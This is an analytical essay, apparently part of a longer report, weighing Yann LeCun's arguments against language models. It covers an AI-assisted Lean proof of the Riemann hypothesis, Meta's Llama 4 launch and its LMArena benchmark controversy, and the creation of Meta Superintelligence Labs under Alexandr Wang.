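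Brando Miranda at Stanford accepts the algebra. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) questions whether the two assumptions, that errors are independent and that a model cannot recover from them, hold in real systems. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun had already acknowledged that independence was a strong assumption when he made the argument to the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024. Fridman asked him whether a model's training might lead it back towards the truth as it went along.

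The share of answers that contain an error depends on whether errors are independent, as well as on the error rate. At a rate of one error per thousand tokens, answers of 1,000 tokens contain one error each on average. If the errors are independent, most of the answers will contain at least one. If instead a tenth of the answers contain ten errors each and the rest contain none, nine answers in ten are right at the same average error rate. Real errors do cluster, because a model that lacks information about a subject will make many mistakes about it, while a model that has the information may make none.

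The assumption that a model cannot recover from a mistake has fared even worse. In the LessWrong discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one participant points out that a model which writes out its reasoning can reach a wrong answer, detect the mistake and correct it. The probability of error then rises and falls, which LeCun's formula doesn't allow. This objection was fairly speculative when chatbots answered straight away, but such corrections became ordinary once companies began to sell reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had learned to go back over its earlier steps just from being rewarded for correct final answers.

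The formula still applies when a model corrects some of its errors. If it catches and repairs a fraction *c* of them, the effective error rate is *e*(1 − *c*). If *c* is 99% and *e* is still 0.001, the probability of getting 1,000 tokens right rises from 37% to 99%, but at 100,000 tokens it is back to 37%. Long answers still eventually fail, but at a hundred times the length. LeCun's defenders can say that this is all he meant, but engineers can keep moving the limit, so "doomed" is not a natural word for it.

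In March 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that the length of software task the best models could finish half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It measured length by how long the task takes a person. Two months later the philosopher Toby Ord found that the same data fitted a constant risk of failure for every minute of human work. This means a model's chance of success falls exponentially as tasks get longer, much as LeCun had argued it does with each extra token. Ord's finding is probably the best evidence that LeCun's argument had some merit. But the decline was less of an obstacle than LeCun expected, because each new generation of models could take on longer tasks before its chance of success fell to half.

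The most extreme test came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that it ran to 17 million lines, probably more Lean than people had written in the language's history. The next day, independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers and found every step valid.

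Under LeCun's assumptions this could not have happened. Even if each line counted as a single token, a model that could not correct itself would need an error rate below about one in 25 million to have an even chance of getting 17 million lines right. Claude is very unlikely to be that reliable, but it didn't need to be, because Lean rejects any step that does not follow and the model can then try another.

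Computer checking seems to make a large practical difference. On the day of the announcement, Aaronson (2026) observed in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that mathematicians had not had to retract any AI result that came with a Lean certificate, while several without one had been withdrawn. LeCun could fairly cite the withdrawn results as evidence that, without such checking, these models still produce long arguments with mistakes in them.

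*The wall confronting large language models*, by Peter Coveney and Sauro Succi (2025), reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. It starts from scaling laws, the regular relations between a model's error and the amount of data and computing power used to train it. The returns diminish steeply. If error fell with the tenth root of computing power, for example, halving the error would take about a thousand times as much computing power. Coveney and Succi conclude that it is "intractable by any reasonable measure" to make language models reliable enough for science by adding data and computing power. They may be right about a model's unaided answers, but in 2026 AI met mathematicians' standard of reliability, the strictest in science, with a method that needed less computing power. The model was allowed to make mistakes, and a program rejected them.

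This only helps where such a program exists. Nothing like Lean can check a legal strategy or a plan for a factory, so the model or a person has to find the mistakes. The argument from accumulating error has failed as a general law about language models, but it remains a reasonable warning about long work that nobody can easily check.

### Acting and planning

LeCun now relies most on his argument about planning. He told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that a system that acts in the world needs "the ability to predict the consequences of its own actions" (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). He asked how anyone could be sure, without that ability, that the system would act safely or get the job done. He thinks a language model has no separate model of the world in which to try out an action before taking it.

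LeCun told Manyika that a system that plans can handle a situation it has never faced because it searches for its actions. A "pure LLM" doesn't search. It produces one likely token after another, and developers have to train it for every kind of situation it may face. LeCun accepts that some newer systems do search, by having a language model write many candidate answers while a second neural network scores them and picks the best. He compares this to chess and Go programs, which consider many possible moves and explore only the promising ones, and says the basic idea goes back to the 1960s.

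By the end of 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a code editor and a terminal, and work through many steps without help. It seems hard to do a day's programming without some grasp of how changing one file will affect the others. LeCun had said in Seoul that systems acting in "the real world or the digital world" must be able to predict the consequences of their actions. The agents' success means he is wrong about at least one thing. Either language models can make such predictions in software, or a system can do a good deal of useful work there without them.

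Both are probably true to some extent. An agent that isn't sure what a change will do can use trial and error instead of foresight: it can make the change, run the tests, read the error message and undo it, and each attempt takes a few seconds. A surgeon or the operator of a chemical plant can't do that. LeCun's requirement is therefore much more convincing for the industrial uses he has in mind for world models than for office work on a computer. Some mistakes on a computer are also permanent, such as deleting a customer's only copy of a database, and his question about safety is fair in those cases.

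Mathematics tests planning better than software does, because an important proof may depend on choosing a distant goal and working out what is needed to reach it. For the Riemann hypothesis, the question is then who chose that goal.

### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis

Gary Marcus, who had sided with LeCun in his quarrel with Meta, argued two days after the announcement that people were giving the AI too much credit. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing". But he said that Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician who also understands AI, had guided the work over months rather than simply typing in a request to solve the problem. As far as Marcus could tell, no current AI could have done it alone.

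Alpöge's account gives Claude more credit. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from the letter that accompanied the proof. In it, Alpöge says he had the two of them combining two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified "toy" setting. He then guided them to the right setting for the full problem, after which "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He credits Claude with choosing how many times to repeat a certain construction, a detail he expected to astonish fellow mathematicians. His timeline of the advances leading up to the proof runs from an OpenAI result on 6 October to 16 November, so the decisive stretch took about six weeks.

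It seems that Alpöge chose the direction and Claude then did most of the hardest work. Claude did not set out on its own to solve a great problem, but Marcus's point about guidance only weakly supports LeCun's argument. The later steps were long and new, and nobody could have trained Claude on the answer. A system that could only repeat what it had seen, or could not look beyond the next step, would have been no use to Alpöge at that stage.

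Marcus also wrote that, so far as he had heard, the proof introduced no new techniques. But in the letter, Alpöge describes one of the ideas behind it as "new and shocking" and names the new methods that came out of the toy setting. Marcus also took seriously the letter's figure of 250,000 pages for the length of the proof, which Alpöge later said he had made up for fun. The real length is about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

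His best argument is that the proof depended on tools that have no equivalent in biology, business or robotics. Alpöge and Claude had Lean and mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that hundreds of people had spent years writing in a form that Lean can check. Marcus compares the result to IBM's computer Deep Blue beating the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which was also astonishing but did not generalise to much else.

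The comparison is only half right, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and answers questions about nearly everything. Lean and mathlib are the specialised parts, and Marcus has good reason to doubt that anyone can build their equivalent for running a business. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned for decades that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, makes the same distinction as Marcus between tasks that can be tested and those that can't, but is much more alarmed by what AI could do on the testable ones. He expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes improving AI.

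The proof surprised almost everyone. A week before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus still expected it in 2035, and in July they had expected it in the 2040s. This is a reason to be careful with confident claims about what language models can't do, including LeCun's. The remaining gaps are also more interesting now, because they have lasted through a year in which many others closed.

### What LeCun says about the results

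LeCun was in Seoul on 12 October, after the first of the autumn's major proofs and before the Riemann hypothesis was resolved. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that he acknowledged AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, but said robots still struggle with household tasks that a ten-year-old can do without training. Nam reports that he said language models excel at coding and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most information in the real world is much less predictable. According to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (Park, 2026), he said that, apart from mathematics and software development, today's AI only reproduces knowledge humanity has already accumulated.

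LeCun had a reason to expect language models to do well in programming and mathematics before they produced their most famous results there, which weakens the possible criticism that he was making exceptions for whatever AI had just learned to do. In the conversation with Manyika, published earlier in 2026, he had already singled out programs and mathematical proofs as outputs that a computer can check, so that a system can rate its own work and learn from the result. According to Video Highlight's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, a set of notes on his Unsupervised Learning interview in May, he also made the exception because language is itself the material of reasoning in mathematics.

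LeCun seems to have underestimated how large the exception would be. According to the same notes, he said that language models are good at solving problems but lack the creativity for higher-level work, such as designing software architecture. A new approach to the Riemann hypothesis is hard to describe as uncreative, even with Alpöge's guidance. Mathematics and software are also a big part of what people mean by intelligence. If AI can produce new knowledge in both, it is odd to treat them as a minor exception to the claim that AI only repeats what people already know.

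### What the results leave open

The proofs have little to do with physical understanding, where LeCun's case is now strongest. His evidence is mostly that certain machines don't exist. In Seoul he said that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can do around the house, and that no car can drive itself under all conditions, though any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice. At the RAISE Summit in July he added that no machine can match a house cat.

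This evidence is good, but it doesn't specifically support world models. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in several cities, so a car that can drive anywhere is a demanding standard. Robots also need hands, motors and batteries, which a better model of the world would not supply. Most importantly, nobody has built a domestic robot of this kind by any method, including LeCun's. Its absence shows that the problem is hard and that progress on language has not solved it, but not that world models will solve it.

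LeCun has since offered more direct evidence. In October 2026, he and Randall Balestriero published a study that they say shows a small model forming a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size (Cadot, 2026, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve...*).

Learning from little data is also unresolved. Claude needed a vast amount of text, and then a large library of checked mathematics, before it could help to prove anything. LeCun told Manyika that developers fine-tune language models on common questions but can never cover the "long tail" of unusual ones, where a system that had seemed very clever may suddenly look stupid. Developers can avoid this problem in mathematics and programming, because a computer can generate new exercises and mark them, so they don't have to pay an expert. This is much harder for questions that only an expert can judge.

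Open-ended work is the hardest of these to assess because it often depends on judging which problem to work on or which idea is worth having, and no test can settle that in advance. Alpöge supplied much of that judgment himself in the Riemann proof. Yang's article mentions a paper by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, who argues that language models can't replace human genius because they don't make the necessary creative leaps. Zahavy thinks they would first need to run simulations in a virtual environment and get a feel for physical reality. His view is quite close to LeCun's, although he works at one of the companies LeCun criticises.

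The proofs themselves show a hint of the same weakness. In September 2026 OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians thought the proof was correct but had learned very little from it. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University. LeCun thinks the root of science, and perhaps of intelligence, is finding a representation that keeps what matters and discards the rest. Astronomers did this when they put the Sun in the middle, which explained the odd backward motion of the planets. An AI that reaches the right answer in tens of thousands of unreadable pages has not obviously done the same. But the length may reflect haste more than a lack of ability. Alpöge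 thinks most of his proof is unnecessary and expects people to simplify it a great deal, and AI may well help.

### What counts as a language model

Much of this dispute depends on what people mean by "LLM". The systems of 2026 all begin with text prediction, but their developers then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to favour the kinds of attempts that score well. They also train it on images and give it tools to search the web, run programs or check proofs in Lean.

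LeCun can say that the additions prove his point. He argued that text prediction alone would not be enough, and the companies did have to add search, feedback and checking, all of which he says a pure language model lacks. On this reading, he was right about language models, and the successes of 2026 came from systems that are more than pure language models.

LeCun's opponents can answer that a model which predicts text is still at the centre of these systems and that the additions were fairly easy to make. Adam Brown, a physicist and researcher at Google, defended language models in a public debate with LeCun. The Decoder reports that Brown compared their training to biological evolution, where a rule as simple as having the most offspring led to very complex results. If Brown is right, the simplicity of predicting the next token is not an objection to language models, because a system may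 have to learn a great deal about the world to predict well.

If LeCun means only pure text predictors, his claim is easier to defend but much less important. Few people would disagree with him, since hardly anyone still proposes to reach superintelligence that way. His claim is bold if he means that the whole line of development is a dead end, including the additions to text prediction. The proofs and the long software tasks are evidence against that broader claim, though they don't refute it.

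LeCun's argument applies to Meta's work only if "LLM" includes models trained to do more than predict text. Meta was never building pure text predictors. It had trained the chat versions of its Llama models on human feedback since 2023, and it was paying its new recruits to add whatever else would make the models more capable.

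## Llama 4 and the pressure to move faster

LeCun blames management more than the limits of predicting text for Meta's language models falling behind. He told Heikkilä that Zuckerberg pressed the GenAI organisation to develop and release models faster, and that communication between GenAI and the researchers broke down. In his account, GenAI then passed over FAIR's newer ideas for ones that were "essentially safe and proved", and Meta fell behind. Heikkilä calls Llama 4, released in April 2025, a flop.

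Whether the pressure and GenAI's caution explain Llama 4's disappointing results depends partly on dates.

### When the pressure began

Heikkilä writes that Meta "switched gears aggressively on AI last year". She met LeCun in December 2025 and her article came out in January 2026, so "last year" could mean 2024 or 2025. The article also uses "last June" to mean June 2025, which makes 2025 more likely. A large language model takes many months to design and train, so pressure in 2024 could have shaped Llama 4 from the start, but pressure in early 2025 would have come after Meta had settled much of the design. Pressure that came after the model's release in April 2025 could not have affected it.

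Zuckerberg raised the target for Llama in January 2025. In remarks on Meta's quarterly results, which the independent AI researcher Willison (2025) reproduced on 30 January, he said that Llama 3 was meant to make open models competitive with closed ones, and that "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead". He also said that Llama 4 mini had finished pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Meta had therefore already chosen the basic methods for at least part of the Llama 4 family.

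Ten days earlier, DeepSeek had released R1, an open-weights reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's best. Until then, Meta had led in open models. *Meta Superintelligence*, an analysis by Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, calls the loss of that lead "the real wake-up call" for Zuckerberg. This fits LeCun's account if the pressure he remembers began early in 2025.

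Reports of the delays complicate this account slightly. According to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks*, The Information had reported that Meta repeatedly pushed back the launch because the model did not meet internal expectations. After the release, Kalley Huang and Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information wrote that Meta might have rushed it. Asked why Llama 4 had come out on a Saturday, Zuckerberg replied, "That's when it was ready." A team can miss several deadlines and still release a model too early, but the postponements show that Meta's managers wanted a better model as well as a quick release, and were willing to wait for it, at least for a while.

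### What Meta released

Meta released two models on 5 April 2025, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a third, Behemoth. All three were mixture-of-experts models. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so it can store a great deal without using all its parameters (its weights) for every word. In Maverick, each token goes to one expert that all tokens share and to one of 128 others. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), the launch announcement, gives these sizes:

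| Model | Parameters used per token | Total parameters | Experts | Status in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | 16 | Released |
| Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | 128 | Released |
| Behemoth | 288 billion | Nearly 2 trillion | 16 | Still training |

Maverick thus uses about 4% of its parameters for any one token. Meta trained it partly to reproduce the predictions of the larger Behemoth model, a method called distillation.

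Meta claimed that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of benchmarks, and matched DeepSeek's much larger V3 model on reasoning and coding. It said Scout could take in 10 million tokens at once, against 128,000 for Llama 3. However, Meta had trained Scout on inputs of at most 256,000 tokens and was relying on it to handle ones about forty times longer. Much of Meta's evidence came from a test in which the model has to find one fact hidden in a long text. In Interconnects' *Llama 4*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out that passing this test is necessary but not sufficient for a good long-context model.

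These details don't fit well with LeCun's description of a group that only did what was safe. Llama 4 was Meta's first mixture-of-experts family and its first to learn from text, images and video together from the start of training. Meta also changed how the models track word order and devised a new way of choosing training settings. DeepSeek and Mistral had already released successful mixture-of-experts models, so some of this was new only to Meta. GenAI could have been copying methods that had worked elsewhere, which is close to what LeCun alleges, but changing so many things at once was still risky.

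LeCun did not tell Heikkilä which ideas GenAI had refused. A method FAIR researchers published in April 2024 would fit his complaint. It trains a model to predict several tokens at a time instead of one. DeepSeek built a version of it into V3 that December and credited the FAIR paper. Meta did not mention the method when it described Llama 4's training. If GenAI did pass it over, a competitor got more out of FAIR's research than Meta's own product group did. But the method was meant to improve language models, so it doesn't support LeCun's case for world models.

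### Two models called Maverick

The controversy began with a leaderboard. LMArena, which also goes by the name Chatbot Arena, lets anyone type in a question and see answers from two unnamed models. The user votes for the better answer, and LMArena turns the votes into scores much as chess organisations rate players. If model A has score *R*ₐ and model B has score *R*ᵦ, the predicted chance that a user prefers A is

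P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400)).

Meta announced a score of 1417 for Maverick, second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the same sentence it said that the score belonged to "an experimental chat version". Meta had optimised this version for conversation and never released its weights, so the model people could download was a different one. Simon Willison told The Verge that he was kicking himself for not reading the small print, and that the score was "completely worthless" to him because he couldn't use the model that was tested.

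LMArena responded on 8 April by publishing more than 2,000 of the contests. According to The Decoder (2025), the experimental model's answers were consistently longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoji. LMArena also added the released version of Maverick to the leaderboard, where it scored about 1,270 and ranked 32nd on 12 April. By the formula above, users would prefer the experimental version to the released one about 70% of the time.

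Models in that range of the leaderboard were on average about five points apart, so the fall of thirty places makes the gap look larger than it was. Still, losing 70% of contests to a sibling model is a large difference. The released Maverick was a respectable model for its time. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it level with DeepSeek-V3 on an index that combines many benchmarks, 15th of the 101 models the group was tracking at its release. Maverick solved 73% of a set of hard competition mathematics problems, against 50% for a Llama model from July 2024. Calling it a flop is fair if the standard is Zuckerberg's own goal of leading the field.

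heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one "experimental". LMArena still said that Meta's interpretation of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and promised to change the policy. Meta's spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants".

Zuckerberg was more direct later that month in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*. He said it had been "relatively easy" for the team to tune a version of Maverick that could be near the top, and that the released model had no such tuning. He offered this as evidence that benchmarks are easy to game and that Meta was right to judge its models by how people used them in its apps. He was also admitting, eight months before LeCun did,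 that the headline score came from a specially tuned model.

### Different models for different benchmarks

LeCun told Heikkilä that the "results were fudged a little bit". Heikkilä then writes, without quotation marks, that the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* put quotation marks around that clause as though LeCun had said it, and other reports may have spread the same mistake. The paraphrase is presumably a fair summary of what he told her, but its exact wording can't be reliably attributed to him.

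An invented example shows why the practice would matter. Suppose a company trains three variants of a model and tests each one on conversation, coding and mathematics, with scores out of 100:

| | Conversation | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A | 90 | 55 | 60 | 68 |
| Variant B | 70 | 80 | 65 | 72 |
| Variant C | 65 | 60 | 85 | 70 |
| Best score in each column | 90 | 80 | 85 | 85 |
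| A competitor's single model | 78 | 78 | 78 | 78 |

If the company publishes only the best score in each column, it appears to beat the competitor on every test, even though the competitor's model has a better average than any of the three variants. No single model has the scores 90, 80 and 85. Each score is still a real test result, so it is reasonable to call the results "fudged" but wrong to call them "invented".

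The public record confirms one case of this, the LMArena score. Meta advertised the chat version's score with LMArena voters alongside the released model's results on other tests. If LeCun meant that the team also switched models between the other benchmarks, his allegation was more serious, but neither he nor anyone else has specified the tests or model variants.

Some critics had accused Meta of a different kind of cheating, training the models on the test questions. A model that has seen the questions can score well by remembering the answers. Unlike a composite table, this would inflate the scores of a model that people can download. Ahmad Al-Dahle, the head of GenAI, denied it on X, writing "that's simply not true and we would never do that". He attributed the uneven quality people were seeing to early problems in the software that ran the models. Outsiders can't check the denial directly,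 because Meta keeps its training data secret. LeCun's remark doesn't contradict it, though, since a team can choose flattering variants without training on a test.

### Twenty-seven private tests

Three weeks after the launch, researchers, many of them at the AI company Cohere, published evidence that Meta had tested far more models on the leaderboard than it had announced. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million contests involving 243 models. To find unannounced models, they also sampled live contests between January and March 2025 and worked out which companies the anonymous models belonged to. They counted 27 from Meta, all in the month before Llama 4 came out, and ten from Google. LMArena's separate leaderboard for questions about images had another 16 from Meta, bringing Meta's total to 43.

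Private testing can raise a score even when none of the variants is better than the others. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so some come out too high by luck. If a company tests *N* variants and publishes only the highest score, then on average

E[max(score₁, …, score*ₙ*)] > E[score*ₖ*],

which means that the published figure is biased upwards. Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other companies' models in between. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

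LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as LMArena had room for. The scores of the two identical models were within each other's margins of error. LMArena also objected that Singh and colleagues had themselves chosen the spread of scores in the simulation they used to estimate the advantage from private testing. By LMArena's calculation, a company gains only about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and the advantage disappears as new votes come in.

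LMArena has the stronger argument about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues put the simulated gain at about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another, so neither figure is very reliable. Their experiment suggests a smaller effect. Its margins of error were about 20 points either way, and if these are the usual 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical models would score only about 20 points above the average by luck. The two versions of Maverick were about 150 points apart, so Meta must have gained most of that by tuning the model to please voters.

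Private tests can also help with the tuning, because they show a company which kinds of answers people like. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on data from the leaderboard, its success rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that the result may not carry over to human voters, because the test uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge. Still, LMArena promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, which suggests it thought private testing made some difference.

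Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard and LMArena needs the large companies to take part. Neither disputes that Meta had dozens of variants to choose from. This makes it plausible that a team under pressure would pick a different one for each purpose, but it doesn't prove that Meta did so outside LMArena.

### How much LeCun could know

LeCun is a weak source for the details. In November 2025, Blockchain News reported, he said he had never worked directly on any Llama model. A month later he told Heikkilä how the Llama 4 team had chosen its results, without explaining how he knew.

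LeCun had some opportunity to find out what happened. He and Al-Dahle both still reported to Chris Cox when Llama 4 came out, and he knew many people who had moved from FAIR to GenAI. A chief AI scientist would probably have heard what went wrong with his company's most important model. But he could have read in the April newspapers everything he is known to have told Heikkilä about the benchmarks. His remark got so much attention because Meta's own chief AI scientist had used the word "fudged", but it added almost nothing that anyone can check. Slashdot gave him too much credit as a source when it wrote in its headline that he "confirms" the manipulation.

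LeCun is a better witness to how GenAI treated FAIR. According to Video Highlight's notes on his May 2026 podcast interview, he said that FAIR had become isolated inside Meta and the rest of the company did not pursue its ideas. He would have seen GenAI turn ideas down, but he may not have known why. GenAI could have lacked time, or honestly judged that an idea would not work.

### Behemoth

Behemoth was the model that might have put Meta ahead of its competitors. Zuckerberg told Patel in April that it would be Meta's first model "sort of at the frontier". Meta claimed that Behemoth already beat GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several math and science tests.

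Meta had planned to release Behemoth in April, at its first conference for developers, then moved the date to June, and by May had postponed it to the autumn or later, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Behemoth AI model delay signals struggles to match new paradigms*. These dates come from a Wall Street Journal report, and Meta never publicly committed to one. According to Reuters' *Meta delays release of its 'Behemoth' AI model, WSJ reports* (2025), Meta delayed the model because engineers were struggling to improve it significantly and staff doubted it was enough of an advance on earlier versions to justify releasing it. In August the New York Times reported that Meta would abandon the model after disappointing tests.

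TBPN Digest (2025), which summarises an analysis by SemiAnalysis, attributes Llama 4's problems to its design. Meta's methods for handling attention (how the model relates words to one another) and for assigning tokens to experts suited large-scale pre-training but not the methods that had since become important. On this account, GenAI's trouble came from technical bets that turned out badly. LeCun could answer that ever larger pre-training was still the safe general direction, since it had worked for years, even if the engineering was risky.

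### What happened to the GenAI organisation

LeCun said that Zuckerberg was "really upset" about Llama 4, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved in this" and sidelined all of GenAI. Zuckerberg publicly told Patel in April that he was "pretty happy" with the first Llama 4 models, but a chief executive promoting a new product would say that whatever he thought.

Within weeks, the Wall Street Journal reported that senior executives were frustrated with the team behind Llama 4 and blamed it for the lack of progress on Behemoth (quoted in Nusca, 2025, *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*). The Journal's sources don't appear to have included LeCun, and the report came out about seven months before his interview. A year later, Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues wrote that the "disastrous" release had led Zuckerberg to rebuild his entire AI organisation (*The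 Future of Meta Superintelligence*, 2026, also for SemiAnalysis).

Zuckerberg reorganised Meta's AI work in stages. In May 2025 he split GenAI's work between a group for AI products and one called AGI Foundations, which kept the Llama models. Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel led AGI Foundations together. In June Meta invested in Scale AI and set up Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) under Alexandr Wang. In August Meta reorganised its AI work for the fourth time in six months. It dissolved AGI Foundations, according to Capital Brief's *Meta splits AI division into four new groups in latest restructuring*. Wang's TBD Lab took over the Llama models, and The Information expected several of the lab's leaders to be recruits from Google, Apple and OpenAI. Al-Dahle and Frenkel moved to "strategic" projects under Wang.

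LeCun's account holds up well on the main point, because the people who had built Llama 4 lost control of Meta's language models within about four months. He exaggerates when he says "everyone" and "entire", since Al-Dahle kept leading the work until August and Bloomberg reported that the reorganisation involved no layoffs. Some of GenAI's people must have kept doing similar jobs under new managers. The head of AI products, Connor Hayes, had already left to run Threads, Meta's competitor to X, and that move was not obviously a punishment.

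LeCun's explanation of Zuckerberg's motives is probably right but incomplete. Zuckerberg had other reasons to start again, including that Meta had lost its lead in open-weight models to DeepSeek before Llama 4 came out. Patel and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that Zuckerberg had concluded Meta was short of talent and computing power. He could have hired new leaders for those reasons even if no one had tuned a model for a leaderboard.

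### Reasoning models and poor execution

Llama 4 may have disappointed mainly because Meta was late to adopt reasoning models. OpenAI previewed its first, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek showed with R1 in January 2025 that a company with far fewer resources could build one too. Zuckerberg said that month that Meta's own reasoning models were "looking good". But when Llama 4 came out in April, Willison, in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, found only a "coming soon" page for the reasoning model. Later that month Zuckerberg told Patel that a reasoning version would come out "at some point".

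The benchmark results fit this explanation closely. According to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, the early version of Behemoth beat GPT-4.5 and other conventional models but fell behind o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which reason at length before answering. Meta claimed only that Behemoth was the best of the "non-reasoning models" on some tests, at a time when Meta's rivals were moving to reasoning models.

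Zuckerberg had a commercial reason for not hurrying. He told Patel that people using a consumer product don't want to wait half a minute for an answer, and that a generally good answer in half a second was often a better tradeoff. That makes sense for a chatbot inside WhatsApp, but it was a poor way to lead the field, which was also his stated goal. Engineers who must soon produce both a fast, cheap assistant and the best model in the world may well fall back on familiar methods, so LeCun could be right about the effect of the pressure.

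He could be right about that and still wrong about language models. Reasoning models are language models with further training, and a bolder GenAI could have adopted that training earlier without pursuing world models. After Zuckerberg replaced the leadership, Meta kept to language models and did better. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) called Muse Spark the company's "most credible AI model yet". In July, Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin wrote in *Meta's Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset* (2026) that MSL had many of the ingredients it needed to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. They blamed its remaining difficulties partly on bloated management and over-engineered technology in the teams that supply its computing power. These are ordinary failures of execution that a company building world models could have just as easily.

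After May 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept improving their language models by training them to reason, while Meta was still reorganising. Their progress made Behemoth's expensive failure look like weaker evidence of the dead end LeCun had predicted. The evidence had looked stronger in May, when Nusca wrote that OpenAI had also run into limits with its flagship models and that engineers were reaching "the upper limit" of the current approach.

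## Alexandr Wang's appointment and LeCun's independence

Within weeks of Llama 4's release, Zuckerberg was asking Alexandr Wang how to repair Meta's AI work. Wang ran Scale AI, which pays people to label, rate and write training data for AI companies. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) retells the story from a podcast on which the two men appeared together in October 2026. In April 2025, Zuckerberg sent Wang a WhatsApp message asking if he had time for a call. Two days after the call, Wang sent Zuckerberg a long memo about what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. Its first principle, as Zuckerberg remembers it, was that Meta did not need many people because "talent density is the thing that matters". Another was a willingness to start from scratch.

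Zuckerberg and Wang told this story after things had begun to go well for them, so it may be tidier than what happened. But Zuckerberg largely followed the memo, which was a plan for a small group of highly paid people to build a very good model quickly. FAIR was a large laboratory whose researchers had long chosen their own projects, so it did not obviously fit into that plan.

### The Scale AI deal and TBD Lab

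In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, according to Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*. That price values the whole company at about $29 billion. The shares carry no votes, so Meta did not gain formal control of Scale. At the same time, Meta hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, who was probably a large part of what it was paying for. Scale had worked closely with the leading AI laboratories, and Zuckerberg believed that Wang's contacts and intensity could help him rebuild Meta's research organisation, according to the Financial Times' *Inside Alexandr Wang’s bid to revive Meta’s AI edge* (June 2026).

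In a memo to employees on 30 June 2025, Zuckerberg put all of Meta's "foundations, product, and FAIR teams" into Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), along with a new lab to develop the next generation of models (Goldman, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org*). Wang became Meta's first chief AI officer. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software company GitHub, would lead products and applied research. Zuckerberg named eleven researchers who had come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and called Wang "the most impressive founder of his generation". Goldman saw a risk that Meta's many AI researchers, some of whom had already left, might not like working for Wang, who was not a computer scientist.

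The new lab was called TBD Lab, short for "to be determined". Wang picked about 100 researchers for it, the Financial Times reports, and they work in an area of Meta's headquarters that requires special badges. Wang and Zuckerberg both have offices there. FAIR, by contrast, began with a promise to publish its results.

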